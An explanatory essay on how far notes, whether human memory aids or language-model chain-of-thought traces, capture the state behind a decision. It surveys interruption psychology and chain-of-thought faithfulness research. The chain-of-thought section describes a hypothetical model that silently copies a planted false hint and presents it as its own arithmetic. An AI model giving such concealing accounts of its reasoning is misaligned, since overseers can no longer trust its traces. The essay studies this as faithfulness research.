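# Can Written Notes Carry the Mental State Behind a Reasoner's Decisions?

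## What counts as the state behind a decision, and what it means for a note to carry it

People who have to break off a task often write themselves a note to read when they return. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do something comparable when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain-of-thought, before answering. In both cases, someone may later rely on the text to continue the work or to find out why it went as it did. Psychologists have studied interrupted people since the 1920s. The research on models is much younger, and most of it is about whether a chain-of-thought accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Both lines of research raise the question of how much of whatever was driving the next decision gets into the writing.

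The idea that a note might hold the whole state behind a decision is old. In the paper that defined computation using an abstract machine, Turing (1936) imagined a clerk who works through a calculation on a paper tape and may stop at any point and forget all about it. To be able to resume, the clerk must leave a note of instructions for continuing. Turing wanted the note to replace the clerk's "state of mind" with "a more physical and definite counterpart of it". In the extreme case, the clerk does only one step at a sitting, so each note must tell him how to do that step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the tape together determine how the calculation continues. Because the clerk follows explicit rules, the argument doesn't show that a person halfway through a diagnosis or a negotiation could write such a note.

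### State and sufficiency

A reasoner, whether a person or a program, receives input and then takes a step, such as playing a move, writing a word or picking up the phone. Its *decision-driving state* is whatever, together with the next input, determines how likely each possible next step is. For a person, that may include memories, intentions, mood and a hunch about an opponent.

Computational mechanics, a field that grew out of statistical physics, has an exact version of this idea. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* assigns two histories to the same "causal state" if and only if they give the same distribution over futures, so the state leaves out any detail of the past that doesn't affect what may come next. A proof in *Computational Mechanics* shows that these states are minimal sufficient statistics, meaning they predict the future as well as the whole history does and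 can be worked out from any other summary that predicts equally well. A good note can therefore be much shorter than an account of how its writer reached that point.

That theory has no reader in it, though, and a note does. Write *W* for the writer, *s* for the writer's state, *m* for the note, *R* for the reader, *x* for the next input and *a* for the next action. The note is *sufficient* for that reader when

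$$P_R(a \mid m, x) = P_W(a \mid s, x) \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and every input } x.$$

A note is sufficient if it makes the reader exactly as likely to take each next step as the writer would have been. Whether it is sufficient therefore depends on who reads it. "Same as Tuesday, but with the lid on" may be sufficient for the cook who was in the kitchen on Tuesday but useless to her replacement.

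The equation holds when the reader's distribution over decisions equals the writer's, whether or not those decisions are good. If the writer would have tossed a coin between two routes, a sufficient note leaves the reader equally likely to take either, and a note that reads "go left" fails. The equation also has to hold for every input. Instructions for watering the garden in dry weather are enough for a house-sitter only until it rains. Over a long task, the match has to last, since a reader who takes the same first step as the writer may take a different third step.

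Real notes meet the condition only roughly. For models, researchers often express the shortfall as a Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{KL}(P_W \parallel P_R) = \sum_a P_W(a \mid s, x)\,\log \frac{P_W(a \mid s, x)}{P_R(a \mid m, x)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows large when the reader hardly ever does what the writer would usually have done.

### An adjourned chess game

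Chess players used to break off long games and finish them another day. The guidelines that accompany the *Laws of Chess* of FIDE, the international chess federation, still describe the procedure. The player whose turn it is writes down the next move without playing it, puts both players' scoresheets (their lists of the moves so far) in an envelope, and seals it. The outside of the envelope shows, among other things, the position before the sealed move, the time each player has used, who sealed the move, and any draw offer still open.

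Suppose first that "next step" means any legal move. A diagram of the pieces is then almost sufficient, but the reader must also know whose turn it is and whether certain special rights apply. A king that has moved and returned to its square looks like one that never moved, yet it has lost the right to castle. A pawn that has just advanced two squares may be open to capture *en passant*, as if it had advanced only one, but only on the very next move. FIDE therefore counts two positions as the same only if the same player has the move, the same pieces stand on the same squares, and the possible moves are the same. A few marks added to the diagram can record the side to move and these special rights, and any reader who knows the rules can then work out every legal move without the rest of the game's history.

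If "next step" includes claiming a draw, the same note is no longer enough. A player may claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, or when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Checking the fifty-move rule requires only one more number, the count of moves since the last capture or pawn move. Checking for repetition requires a record of earlier positions. The scoresheets in the envelope contain that record, but it can't be recovered from the diagram, because different move orders, such as 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 and 1. Nf3 Nc6 2. e4 e5, can lead to the same position.

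Now let "next step" mean the move this player would have chosen. Suppose White has spent forty minutes deciding to give up a pawn to open a line for a rook. The position with all its rights contains none of that reasoning. A stranger who took over would form his own plan from the board, and a chess engine would probably find a stronger one. Either could play on legally, and perhaps even win, without playing as White would have. The sealed move records only one decision from White's plan. Under the guidelines, if the envelope goes missing, play continues from the adjourned position with the move the player claims to have sealed, so the record of even that decision depends on the player's memory.

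### Storing, cueing and recording

The envelope also shows that writing can help a reader in different ways. Part of a note may *store content*, as the diagram does, so that anyone who knows the notation can read the information from it. Part of it may be a *cue*, something perceived that helps bring back a memory without containing it. For White, the sight of that rook may be enough to revive the whole plan. Miyata and Norman (1986) described this as "reminding", in which one event causes a person to retrieve the memory of another. A cue need not be text. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) includes strategically placed objects, along with diaries and phone alarms, among the props that people use to remember their intentions. Part of a note may also *record history*, as the scoresheet does. A reader can recover the position by replaying the moves,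 but can't recover the moves from the position.

One short line may do all of this. "Tried the blue cable, still dead" records an action and a fact about the cable, and it may also remind the technician who wrote it of an unwritten suspicion about the power supply. A colleague who reads the line learns the action and the fact but not the suspicion. The line would read the same if the technician had forgotten the suspicion too.

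### The interruption timeline

Studying interrupted people requires marking when a note could be written and when it could help. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003) used a simple timeline in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*. A person is doing a primary task, such as talking with a colleague. An alert comes (the phone rings), the person turns to a secondary task (the call), and at some point they return to the primary task.

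```
 primary task |                  | secondary task |                  | primary task
--------------+------------------+----------------+------------------+------------->
            alert              start             end           first action
              |<interruption lag>|                |< resumption lag >|
```

The *interruption lag* is the time between the alert and the start of the interrupting task, when the person can prepare by writing something down or fixing a goal in mind. The *resumption lag* is the time between leaving the interrupting task and the first action on the original one, and it is the usual measure of how disruptive the interruption was. Trafton and colleagues distinguished two questions that a returning person may try to answer from memory, "Now what was I doing?" and "Now what was I about to do?" Remembering what they were doing can help people work out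 what they were about to do, if they know the usual order of steps.

They explained the return with a model in which goals fade unless use or cues keep them active, so their experiment had to control the cues. After each interruption, the software returned the mouse cursor to the upper left corner of the screen and deactivated every window, so that nobody could mark a place by leaving the cursor on it. Other traces remained on the screen, and people can also resume work by *reconstruction*, inferring from the task's surroundings what they must have been doing. A short resumption lag therefore shows that someone got going quickly, but timing alone cannot show whether she took the step she would have taken without the phone call.

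### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *context* is all the text it can read when it produces the next token: the user's question, any instructions or documents, and what the model has written so far. Its *weights* are the numbers set during training, typically billions of them, and they stay the same from one token to the next.

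To produce one token, the model makes one pass over the context. The pass runs through a stack of layers, each of which computes a large set of intermediate numbers, the *hidden activations*, and it ends in a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. Then the next pass begins, with a context one token longer. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

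$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k),$$

where $S_k$ is the text after *k* steps, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and ⊕ means "append". They go on to treat the growing text as the state of the computation itself.

A chain-of-thought, or reasoning trace, is the part of this text that comes before the final answer. The model generates it by the same loop as the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, gets 13 from the Pythagorean theorem, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm.

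An experimenter can check the sufficiency equation for a model by running the model with and without part of its context and comparing the probabilities it outputs. A person resumes a given task only once, in one way, so the experimenter has to estimate the distribution from many people or many trials.

### Three tests of a note

The simplest test is whether the writer can continue from the note. Private abbreviations are fine here because the writer understands them. The test is weaker for people, who usually remember some of the task when they read their own notes, so their success does not show how much the note contributed. According to *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026), research on the quality of chain-of-thought has always judged a trace with respect to the model that wrote it.

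Whether a different reasoner can continue from a note is a separate question. In *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one model, the provider, writes a trace, and a second model, the receiver, is given a growing share of it. The receiver then answers the same problem, either at once or after further reasoning. The score is the share of correct answers. This is a different standard from the sufficiency equation, because a receiver that repairs the provider's mistake is marked correct even though it has not continued as the provider would have. A receiver may also succeed because it could have solved the problem unaided, so its results without the trace matter as much as its results with it.

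An observer wants to learn from the text why the decision came out as it did, not to continue the work. A surgeon's remark that "we stopped because her blood pressure fell" explains the decision but doesn't help the next team find the clamp. The triangle example is the opposite case. Barez and colleagues suppose that someone adds a false hint to the question, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and that the model copies this line into its working and answers 32 cm without mentioning the hint. Any reader who continues from that trace will also arrive at 32, but an observer will mistake the copied line for the model's own addition error.

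The observer needs a text that is both faithful and complete. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports the causes that produced the decision. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use an older definition, that the explanation aligns with the model's true reasoning process. A text is a *complete record* if it states every factor that made a difference to the decision. A text can therefore be faithful in what it reports and still leave out some causes.

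Researchers disagree about whether faithfulness requires completeness. Barez and colleagues say it does. In their account, each step must affect the conclusion (a step is idle if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged), the conclusion must depend on the steps, and the text must disclose all the critical causes. They also ask for sound reasoning, though less strictly, because a model may reason badly and report it accurately. They do not require the text to describe every internal computation. Zaman and Srivastava object to calling a trace unfaithful merely because it omits a hint. They argue that turning a computation spread across a whole network into a sequence of sentences always loses something, and that a trace may contain enough for an observer to predict the answer without mentioning the hint. Part of this disagreement is about what "faithful" means. The useful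 distinction is between omitting a cause and naming one that was not at work, though both mislead an auditor looking for hints. The copied "32 cm" does both, since it presents copying as addition.

"Complete" has another meaning in the formal work. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) write *P* for the prompt, *C* for the chain-of-thought and *A* for the answer. They call the trace sufficient if $H(A \mid C)$ is low, meaning that little uncertainty about the answer remains given the trace. They measure this with an outside model so that the result doesn't rely on the model that wrote the trace. They call the trace complete if $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$, meaning that the prompt adds almost no information about the answer beyond what the trace provides. They treat whether the model uses the trace as a separate question, which can be settled only by altering the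 trace and seeing whether the answer changes.

Their completeness is close to the condition in the sufficiency equation, that the trace alone gives the same distribution over answers as the trace and prompt together. A trace can meet this condition and still be an incomplete record. Suppose the whole chain-of-thought read "the perimeter is 32 cm", and the model always repeated that figure as its answer. The trace would leave no uncertainty about the answer for the prompt to reduce, so it would be both sufficient and complete in this formal sense, even though it never mentioned the hint.

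## How people hold and retrieve an interrupted goal

People usually remember part of an interrupted task, so how much a note needs to supply depends on whether the interruption erased the intention or left it in memory but hard to retrieve.

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, proposed that people hold goals in ordinary memory, where goals fade and interfere with each other as other memories do. Psychologists had long suspected that memory treats unfinished tasks differently. Zeigarnik reported in 1927 that people remembered interrupted tasks better than completed ones, though later researchers have had trouble repeating the result. Early computer simulations of problem solving often kept goals in a stack, where removing the newest goal uncovers the one beneath it, still intact. People with such a stack would need no notes to resume a task, because ending a phone call would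 uncover the goal they had before it. Altmann and Trafton argued that the stack began as a convenience for researchers who were studying something other than memory, and that psychologists later mistook it for a theory.

### The goal-activation model

In this account, a goal is a mental representation of an intention, such as the intention to move a paragraph to the end of a chapter. Every goal has an *activation*, a number that represents how easily it can be retrieved from memory. When a person tries to remember what to do, they retrieve the most active goal and act on it. Activation fluctuates randomly from moment to moment, so the goal with the highest average activation is usually, but not always, the one retrieved.

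Goals that a person has finished or put aside lose activation gradually, so they linger as clutter. Altmann and Trafton call the expected activation of the strongest item in that clutter the *interference level*. A new goal's activation must exceed this level for the goal to guide behavior. The person raises it by bringing the goal to mind many times in quick succession, which feels like concentrating on it. This takes time, because each repetition lasts about a tenth of a second in their simulation.

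Too much of this strengthening does harm, because a goal that was very active while it mattered stays active afterwards and interferes with newer goals. Altmann and Trafton estimated that a new goal arose about every seven seconds in one laboratory puzzle. At that pace, their formula puts each new goal's activation about 0.65 above the interference level if every goal gets 1.5 seconds of strengthening, but only about 0.30 above it if every goal gets three seconds.

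A suspended goal presents a different difficulty because newer goals become more active in memory while the person deals with the interruption. The person can retrieve the suspended goal through *priming*, in which attending to a cue adds activation to anything linked to that cue in memory. To form the link, the person must have the cue and the goal in mind at about the same time, before the interruption takes over their attention. They must then notice the cue again when they return. A good cue also has few other links. For example, a sticky note that says "don't forget!" on every folder in an office wouldn't help someone recall a particular goal.

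The cue may be an object or another thought. For example, a driver's goal of filling the tank helps them remember to replace the cap. Once the tank is full, that goal no longer reminds them, and drivers sometimes leave the cap on the pump.

### A worked example

Leaving cues aside, the model computes activation from how often and how recently a person has used a goal:

$$\text{activation} = \ln\!\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

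Here *n* is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind, and *T* is the goal's age in seconds. The equation simplifies one from ACT-R, a general computer model of human cognition. According to Trafton and colleagues, the simplified version appears to describe behaviour reasonably well for up to a few tens of seconds, and the full equation may do better over longer periods.

Suppose an editor decides to move a paragraph and brings that goal to mind ten times in four seconds. The phone rings, she answers at once, and for the next thirty seconds she doesn't think about the paragraph. During the last ten seconds of the call she forms another goal, to look up an invoice, and brings it to mind ten times.

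| Goal | Uses (*n*) | Age (*T*) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph, when the call begins | 10 | 4 s | 1.61 |
| Paragraph, when the call ends | 10 | 34 s | 0.54 |
| Invoice, when the call ends | 10 | 10 s | 1.15 |
| Paragraph, when the call ends, after extra rehearsal | 15 | 36 s | 0.92 |

When she hangs up, she will probably remember the invoice rather than the paragraph. A cue has to raise the paragraph goal's activation by about 0.61 to match the invoice's, and even then random fluctuation makes her equally likely to recall either one. To return to the paragraph reliably, she needs a stronger cue. Seeing the paragraph highlighted on the screen might be enough, if she noticed the highlighting before she picked up the phone.

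In the last row of the table, she lets the phone ring for two seconds and uses the time to bring the goal to mind five more times. Its activation is then 1.81 when the call begins and 0.92 when it ends, so the cue has to supply less than 0.25, though she still needs it. If she has used two goals equally often, the older one always has the lower activation. Without a cue, she can therefore retrieve an older goal instead of a newer one only by chance or if she rehearsed it more.

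The figures only illustrate the mechanism. The short equation assumes that a person's uses of a goal are spread evenly over its lifetime, but the editor's all came in one burst before the call. The full equation weights each use by its age, which roughly doubles the gap the cue has to close in the example without extra rehearsal.

### Testing the model on a puzzle

Altmann and Trafton tested their model on existing data from the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle the player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each goal pairs a disk with the peg it should go to. The player has to set aside the goal of moving the largest disk until the smaller disks are out of the way.

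Altmann and Trafton proposed that the disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle serve as cues for retrieving goals. The player has to look at a disk while working out where it should go, and usually sees it again when a later move uncovers it. A simulation based on this idea accounted for 99% of the variance in people's move times on four-disk problems and 95% on five-disk problems. When Altmann and Trafton switched off the simulation's ability to retrieve goals, so that it had to plan again from the board, it accounted for only 52% of the variance on five-disk problems.

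An earlier simulation that stored goals in a stack matched the move times equally well, but it didn't reproduce people's errors. The stack never loses a goal, so the simulation always solved a five-disk problem in the minimum of 31 moves. The activation model sometimes retrieves the wrong goal and makes extra moves. Altmann and Trafton fitted it to the move times and then, without changing its settings, used it to predict how many moves people would need. For five disks, it predicted an average of 50.6, and people took 53.5. For four disks, where the minimum is 15, it predicted 17.7, and people took 19.2.

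Some experiments also seemed to favour a special memory for intentions. People recognised words from actions they were about to perform more readily than words from actions they would only watch. Altmann and Trafton pointed out that participants had two seconds to prepare after learning which actions they would perform. That is long enough to run through a short phrase like "spread the table cloth", so ordinary rehearsal could account for the advantage. They did not test this explanation. If it is correct, the advantage should shrink when people have no time to rehearse.

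### A few seconds' warning

Trafton and colleagues studied what people do in the seconds before an interruption. Seventeen employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory worked on a planning task in which they equipped tanks with fuel and munitions and sent them to attack targets. From time to time, the software switched them for about 30 seconds to a different task, classifying approaching aircraft and other objects as hostile or neutral. Eight participants saw a flashing window and then had eight seconds before the switch, with the mouse and keyboard frozen. The other nine switched immediately. All of them talked aloud as they worked, and nobody told them to prepare.

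Participants with a warning could be heard preparing for an average of 13.5 of their 30 interruptions. Those without a warning, who had to prepare while already classifying aircraft, averaged 3.1. Of all the preparation utterances, 62% were about what to do next, such as one person's plan to "adjust the munitions to get below the payload level when I come back", and 38% rehearsed the current state of the task. Most utterances (79%) referred to something visible on the screen. The other 21% referred to an intermediate result, such as one participant's estimate that a tank would need about 40 munitions when it reached its target.

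The 21% is the interesting figure for anyone who wants to write a useful note. After the break, the screen would still show the payload but not the estimate of 40. People spent most of their spoken preparation on things they could have looked up again, and little on results they would have had to recalculate. They may have had few such results to keep, or they may have rehearsed them silently, which a recording of someone thinking aloud would not capture.

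To measure disruption, Trafton and colleagues subtracted each person's usual time between actions from their resumption lag. By this measure, people with a warning resumed faster in the first of three 20-minute sessions. The two groups did not reliably differ in the second and third sessions, because the people without a warning had improved. The eight-second warning saved at most about four seconds on return. The model implies that one or two seconds of warning would have worked as well, but the researchers did not test shorter warnings.

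### Changing the cues

Trafton and colleagues kept the available cues the same for everyone, but Hodgetts and Jones (2006) varied them in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*. Students at Cardiff University solved Tower of London puzzles, in which the player rearranges coloured disks of equal size to match a picture. The students planned a six-move solution and began to carry it out. On some trials, a mood checklist covered the puzzle after the third move. Hodgetts and Jones then timed how long the students took to complete the fourth move.

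In one experiment, the disks had sometimes swapped colours when students returned to the puzzle after an interruption. The colours in the picture had changed to match, so the planned moves were still correct. Students took 4.83 seconds to complete the next move if the colours were unchanged and 5.69 seconds if they were different, compared with 2.85 seconds without an interruption. A follow-up experiment also changed the peg colours on some trials. Students took 5.72 seconds with no colour change and 6.62 seconds with new disk colours, but new peg colours made no difference, at 5.68 seconds. Peg colour plays no part in solving the puzzle, so a player has little reason to link a planned move to it.

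Hodgetts and Jones also varied what the students could see as the interruption began. The next move took 6.65 seconds when the checklist covered the puzzle at once, and 4.81 seconds when the puzzle first froze in full view for two seconds. Keeping the puzzle visible beside the checklist throughout the interruption gave almost the same result, 4.91 seconds, so a brief view at the start seems to have been enough. The freeze saved about as much time as it took, so the students gained no time overall.

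In the last experiment, which combined the two manipulations, a three-second freeze before the checklist helped students resume only if the disk colours stayed the same. The goal-activation model predicts this pattern, because a link between a planned move and a red disk helps little if the disk in that place is now blue.

In a rival model by Anderson and Douglass (2001), goals also fade, but cues play no role in retrieving them. They thought people rarely bother to prepare because they can usually work out a forgotten goal again from the puzzle in front of them. The benefit of the freeze counts against that view. The effect of the colours is harder to interpret, since unfamiliar colours might also slow someone who is working out the goal again. Hodgetts and Jones add that the students may simply have spent longer checking the picture when the disks looked wrong.

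They think that some of the plan survived, because the students took much less time to resume than the 19 or 20 seconds they had spent planning at the start. That comparison slightly favors their conclusion, because the students had six moves to plan at the start and only three left after the interruption.

### Longer and more demanding interruptions

Activation in the model falls with the logarithm of time, so each extra second of interruption should do less damage than the one before. Earlier research had often found no effect of duration. Gillie and Broadbent (1989) found that neither a 30-second nor a 2.75-minute interruption made people worse at a computer game. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, suspected that such interruptions were too long to show the effect, since most of the fading would be over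 within 30 seconds. They also thought that measures of overall performance were too coarse to detect the effect.

They had students program a simulated video recorder, and every few seconds the software switched them to tracking a moving aeroplane symbol. The interruptions lasted between 3 and 58 seconds. Average resumption lags closely followed the curve

$$\text{lag in milliseconds} = 1032 + 189.4\,\ln(\text{duration in seconds}).$$

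On this curve, lengthening an interruption from 3 to 13 seconds adds about 280 milliseconds to the lag, and lengthening it from 13 to 58 seconds adds about the same amount again. The curve accounts for 98.9% of the variance, but that is the variance among only six averages from 11 people.

Another experiment varied what 36 students had to do during interruptions of 3, 8 or 13 seconds. Some saw a blank screen, some tracked the aeroplane, and others listened to a series of letters and judged whether each came before or after the previous one in the alphabet. The average lags were 1,322 milliseconds with the blank screen, 1,605 with tracking and 1,789 with the letters. Each extra second of interruption added about 39 milliseconds to the lag with the letters, compared with 11 with the blank screen.

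Monk and colleagues attribute the difference to rehearsal. A person looking at a blank screen can keep thinking about the next button to press, while someone comparing letters has little attention to spare. However, they did not measure rehearsal directly, and the tracking result fits this explanation less well. In their first two experiments, each extra second of tracking added more than 30 milliseconds over the same range of durations. In this experiment it added only about 13, and the effect was not statistically significant.

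The lags alone do not show that goals fade with time either, because a longer interruption also gives more thoughts a chance to interfere. Monk and colleagues respond by citing an earlier experiment in which people resumed faster when interruptions were more frequent, although more suspended goals should have caused more interference. They suggest that frequent switching had prompted people to keep rehearsing. They accept that interference contributes strongly to forgetting and claim only that decay matters too.

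### Resuming at the wrong step

Monk and colleagues excluded from these averages any first action that departed from a student's usual sequence (3% to 7% of actions, depending on the experiment). Their lags therefore measure only how quickly people resumed when they returned to the expected place.

Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, studied how interruptions cause people to resume a task at the wrong step. Participants worked repeatedly through seven small decisions in a fixed order, which they remembered with the word UNRAVEL. The display did not show which decision came next, so they had to remember their place. Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled the rate at which people continued with the wrong step. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds, about the time one step takes, doubled it. The interruptions made people lose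 their place in the sequence but did not make them more likely to make a mistake within a step.

The interruptions affected these sequence errors more than they affected response times. The goal-activation model allows for this, because memory returns whichever goal is most active, and a wrong goal may come to mind as quickly as the right one. If the editor hangs up and immediately searches for the invoice, the delay before her next action will be short, even though she has forgotten the paragraph.

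### Decay or inhibition

A goal might also be hard to resume because the person suppressed it to concentrate on the interruption. There is some evidence of this when people switch between simple tasks. Mayr and Keele reported in 2000 that people return more slowly to a task they have just left than to one they left longer ago. Altmann and Trafton admitted that this puzzled them, since in their model a recent goal should be easier to recover. They noted that a goal stack could not explain it either.

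In *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts*, Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2023) looked for inhibition after interruptions. Participants saw digits on a screen and judged their colour, whether they were odd or even, or whether they were above or below five. They made these judgements in an order they had learned. On some trials, a larger digit appeared before the third step, and participants had to make a different kind of judgement about it before continuing. The third step required either the same kind of judgement as the second or a different kind.

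In all three experiments, people were faster to repeat the last judgement than to make a new one, by 138, 159 and 201 milliseconds. If they had suppressed that judgement when they turned to the larger digit, they should have been slow to repeat it. In the first two experiments, the sequences with a repeated judgement also involved fewer kinds of judgement, so they might have been easier to remember. The third experiment equalised the number of kinds, and repeating was still faster. Hirsch and colleagues conclude that the last step stays active during an interruption.

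This fits the idea of lingering activation, though it is weaker evidence for decay. The interruption was always the same length, a single judgement, so the experiments could not show activation falling over time. They also tested whether people suppress the last step, but people might still suppress the larger task it belongs to. The first experiment recorded the two kinds of error separately and, unlike the UNRAVEL study, found no reliable increase in either after an interruption, perhaps because three steps are easier to keep track of than seven.

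### What a note can do in this model

None of these experiments tested written notes, but if the model is right, a note could help. Writing it brings the goal to mind several times, which strengthens the goal. The writer also thinks of the words and the goal together, so the words can become a cue. If the note is in view when the writer returns, it meets both conditions for priming. "Para 3, end" might remind the editor of the whole intention, though a colleague would have to guess whether the paragraph should move to the end or stop there.

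This makes it hard for the writer to judge her own note. While the goal is fresh, almost any reminder seems to work. Altmann and Trafton's simulation has the same problem. It tests whether a goal has been strengthened enough by trying to retrieve it with the help of the cue, but success at that moment overstates the chance of success after the goal has faded. The simulation compensates by requiring two successful attempts in a row, a safeguard that someone rereading her note before answering the phone doesn't have.

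Preparation can also hurt performance. Hodgetts and Jones mention earlier studies in which people did worse when they were encouraged to rehearse their goals or make notes before an interruption, apparently because of added interference.

A resumption lag measures how quickly a person gets to some goal, not how much of her earlier thinking came back with it. Part of the lag is the time it takes to change tasks. In the last session of the tank experiment, people still took about a second longer than usual to act after an interruption, with or without a warning. A long lag may also mean that someone had forgotten nothing and was checking the screen carefully.

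The model also does not measure how much a person remembers along with a goal. A goal in the Tower of Hanoi simulation is just a disk and a destination, without the reasons for the move. Suppose two editors both resume within two seconds and start moving the paragraph to the end. One remembers that she wanted it there because the chapter lacked a conclusion, while the other remembers only where it had to go. If they then find that the last page already has a conclusion, the first may leave the paragraph where it was, while the second carries on. Their resumption lags were identical, so the difference in what they remembered shows only when they reach the unexpected page.

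## How people rebuild an interrupted task from notes and surroundings

An editor who remembers only that a paragraph had to go to the end of a chapter can often work out why. She reads the last page, sees that the chapter stops abruptly, and decides that she must have wanted the paragraph as a conclusion. She has inferred this reason from the chapter, perhaps without remembering any of it.

Salvucci (2010), in *On Reconstruction of Task Context after Interruption*, argued that people often resume a task by looking again at what is in front of them and taking in the information they need to carry on. Earlier theories had treated resumption almost entirely as a matter of memory. Rule, Tabard and Hollan (2017), in *Using Visual Histories to Reconstruct the Mental Context of Suspended Activities*, give the example of a half-completed form, where resuming may only require finding the next empty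 field.

If people reconstruct a goal instead of retrieving it from memory, the time they need depends less on how long they were away than on how much they have to look at and how clearly it shows the next step. Someone filling in a form can resume easily after a week, but someone writing an argument may have to reread all of it after only ten minutes away. Most cases probably involve both retrieval and reconstruction, and people may not be able to tell which they have done.

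### Remembering where to look

Rebuilding a task usually takes some memory, because a person has to know where to look. Ratwani and Trafton (2008), in *Spatial memory guides task resumption*, tracked the eyes of 13 students as they returned to a copying task. The students worked down columns of 11 three-digit numbers and typed each odd number into a box. In half of the columns, addition problems covered the screen for 15 seconds. Students then took 4.5 seconds to enter the next odd number, compared with 1.9 seconds without an interruption.

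When the students resumed, their first look at the column landed on the fourth number on average, rather than at the top, where they might have started if they had lost their place completely. More than half of the time, it landed within two numbers of where they had stopped. It tended to fall a little too high, so they would reread a number or two before going on. These figures don't by themselves prove that the students remembered their place, because someone who always looked at the fourth number would also land close to the right place fairly often.

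A second experiment, with 36 students, gives better evidence. During the interruption, half did addition and the other half compared rotated letters and digits, which occupies spatial memory. After the rotation problems, students' eyes landed 3.5 numbers away from where they had stopped, compared with 2.6 after addition, and they took about half a second longer to resume. The rotation problems do not seem to have been harder, since students answered more than twice as many of them as addition problems, with the same accuracy.

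Ratwani and Trafton suggested that people remember a place, look there, and find a cue that brings back the goal through priming. In their task, the rule was always to copy the odd numbers, so a student who found the right row knew everything she needed to continue.

### When the task changes in the meantime

Remembering where they left off is less useful to drivers or air traffic controllers, because the situation changes while they attend to something else. According to threaded cognition, a theory of multitasking, their memory of the situation goes out of date immediately, and they must look again to update it. Labonté and Vachon (2021), in *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, expected people to rely less on memory and more on looking as interruptions grew longer.

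In one experiment, 110 people watched 12 slowly moving dots, five red and seven black. After 15 to 25 seconds, the dots stopped and all turned black, and participants had to pick out the five that had been red. On some trials, arithmetic problems hid the dots for 5, 15 or 30 seconds before this choice, while the dots kept moving. A dot moved 0.5 to 1.25 times its own width in 5 seconds and 3 to 7.5 times its width in 30 seconds, so after the longest interruption its old position was a poor guide to where it was now.

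Labonté and Vachon also measured each person's skill at visual search and their working memory capacity, which is the ability to keep information in mind despite distraction. People with greater working memory capacity identified the dots more accurately, whatever the length of the interruption. People who were good at visual search resumed faster, but only after interruptions of 15 or 30 seconds. As Labonté and Vachon had predicted, visual search became more important with longer interruptions, but memory did not become less important.

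That second result is unsurprising, because once all the dots are black, nothing on the screen shows which ones used to be red, and a person who remembered nothing could only guess. Visual search is also an indirect measure of reconstruction. Labonté and Vachon had to choose some substitute because, as Salvucci had warned, reconstruction varies so much between tasks that it is hard to describe in general.

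Thirty seconds is also a short time to be away from a task. Rule and colleagues cite a workplace study in which people left more than a quarter of their suspended activities until the next day or later.

### Ten thousand programming sessions

Programmers are convenient to study over longer breaks because their editing software can record what they do when they return. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed almost 10,000 sessions of ordinary work by 85 programmers. They counted a new session when activity resumed after a gap of at least 15 minutes. They measured *edit lag*, the time from the programmer's return to the first change in the code, instead of resumption lag.

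Excluding the shortest sessions, there were 5,175 in which programmers changed code. They made their first change within a minute in only 10% of these sessions, and took more than half an hour in about 30%.

The recordings also showed where 12 of the programmers went in the code. These 12 changed code in 1,213 sessions. In 91 of the sessions (7.5%), they continued editing the method (a named block of code) they had last edited, without looking anywhere else first. In another 118, they looked elsewhere and then returned to that method. In the remaining 83%, they made their first change in a different place. When they looked around, they typically visited 2 to 12 places before changing anything.

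People would behave this way whether they were rebuilding a task by reading or starting a new one, and the recordings cannot distinguish the two cases. Parnin and Rugaber therefore treat their figures as upper limits on what people do in order to resume. A gap in the recording also may not be an interruption, since a programmer who spent 20 minutes looking for an answer on the web would seem to have stopped work.

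Programmers who continued with the last method they had edited made their first change within a minute in 35% of sessions. Parnin and Rugaber compare this with 10% for all sessions, but the 35% comes from only 12 of the 85 programmers. The fairer comparison is with sessions in which the same 12 looked elsewhere first, when they made their first change within a minute 16% of the time. Even this difference may not mean that returning to the last edit helps, because people may be more likely to stay where they are when the remaining work is easy.

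Oulasvirta (2006) emphasised that people can quickly and accurately reactivate selected parts of their knowledge when they switch tasks. Skilled programmers, for instance, can build a large mental picture of a program from pieces of code seen in no particular order. A long edit lag, like a long resumption lag, may therefore come from checking rather than forgetting.

### The right step for the wrong reason

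Rule and colleagues recorded and interviewed 10 web developers, scientific writers and graphic designers as they returned to long-term projects. People in all three professions came up with stories to explain what they found in their documents, such as a sudden change in the quality of the writing or the shape of a block of code. They used these stories to work out where they had stopped, what they had planned to do and why.

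In another study, Rule and colleagues showed people small pictures of their own computer screens from earlier work. Many could describe in detail what they had been doing and thinking, sometimes from very little information. People gave more detailed and accurate accounts from pictures of the whole screen than from cropped or animated pictures.

However, the same trace may have more than one explanation. A writer who finds a clumsy paragraph in her draft may conclude that she was tired when she wrote it, though in fact she had pasted in a colleague's notes and meant to rewrite them.

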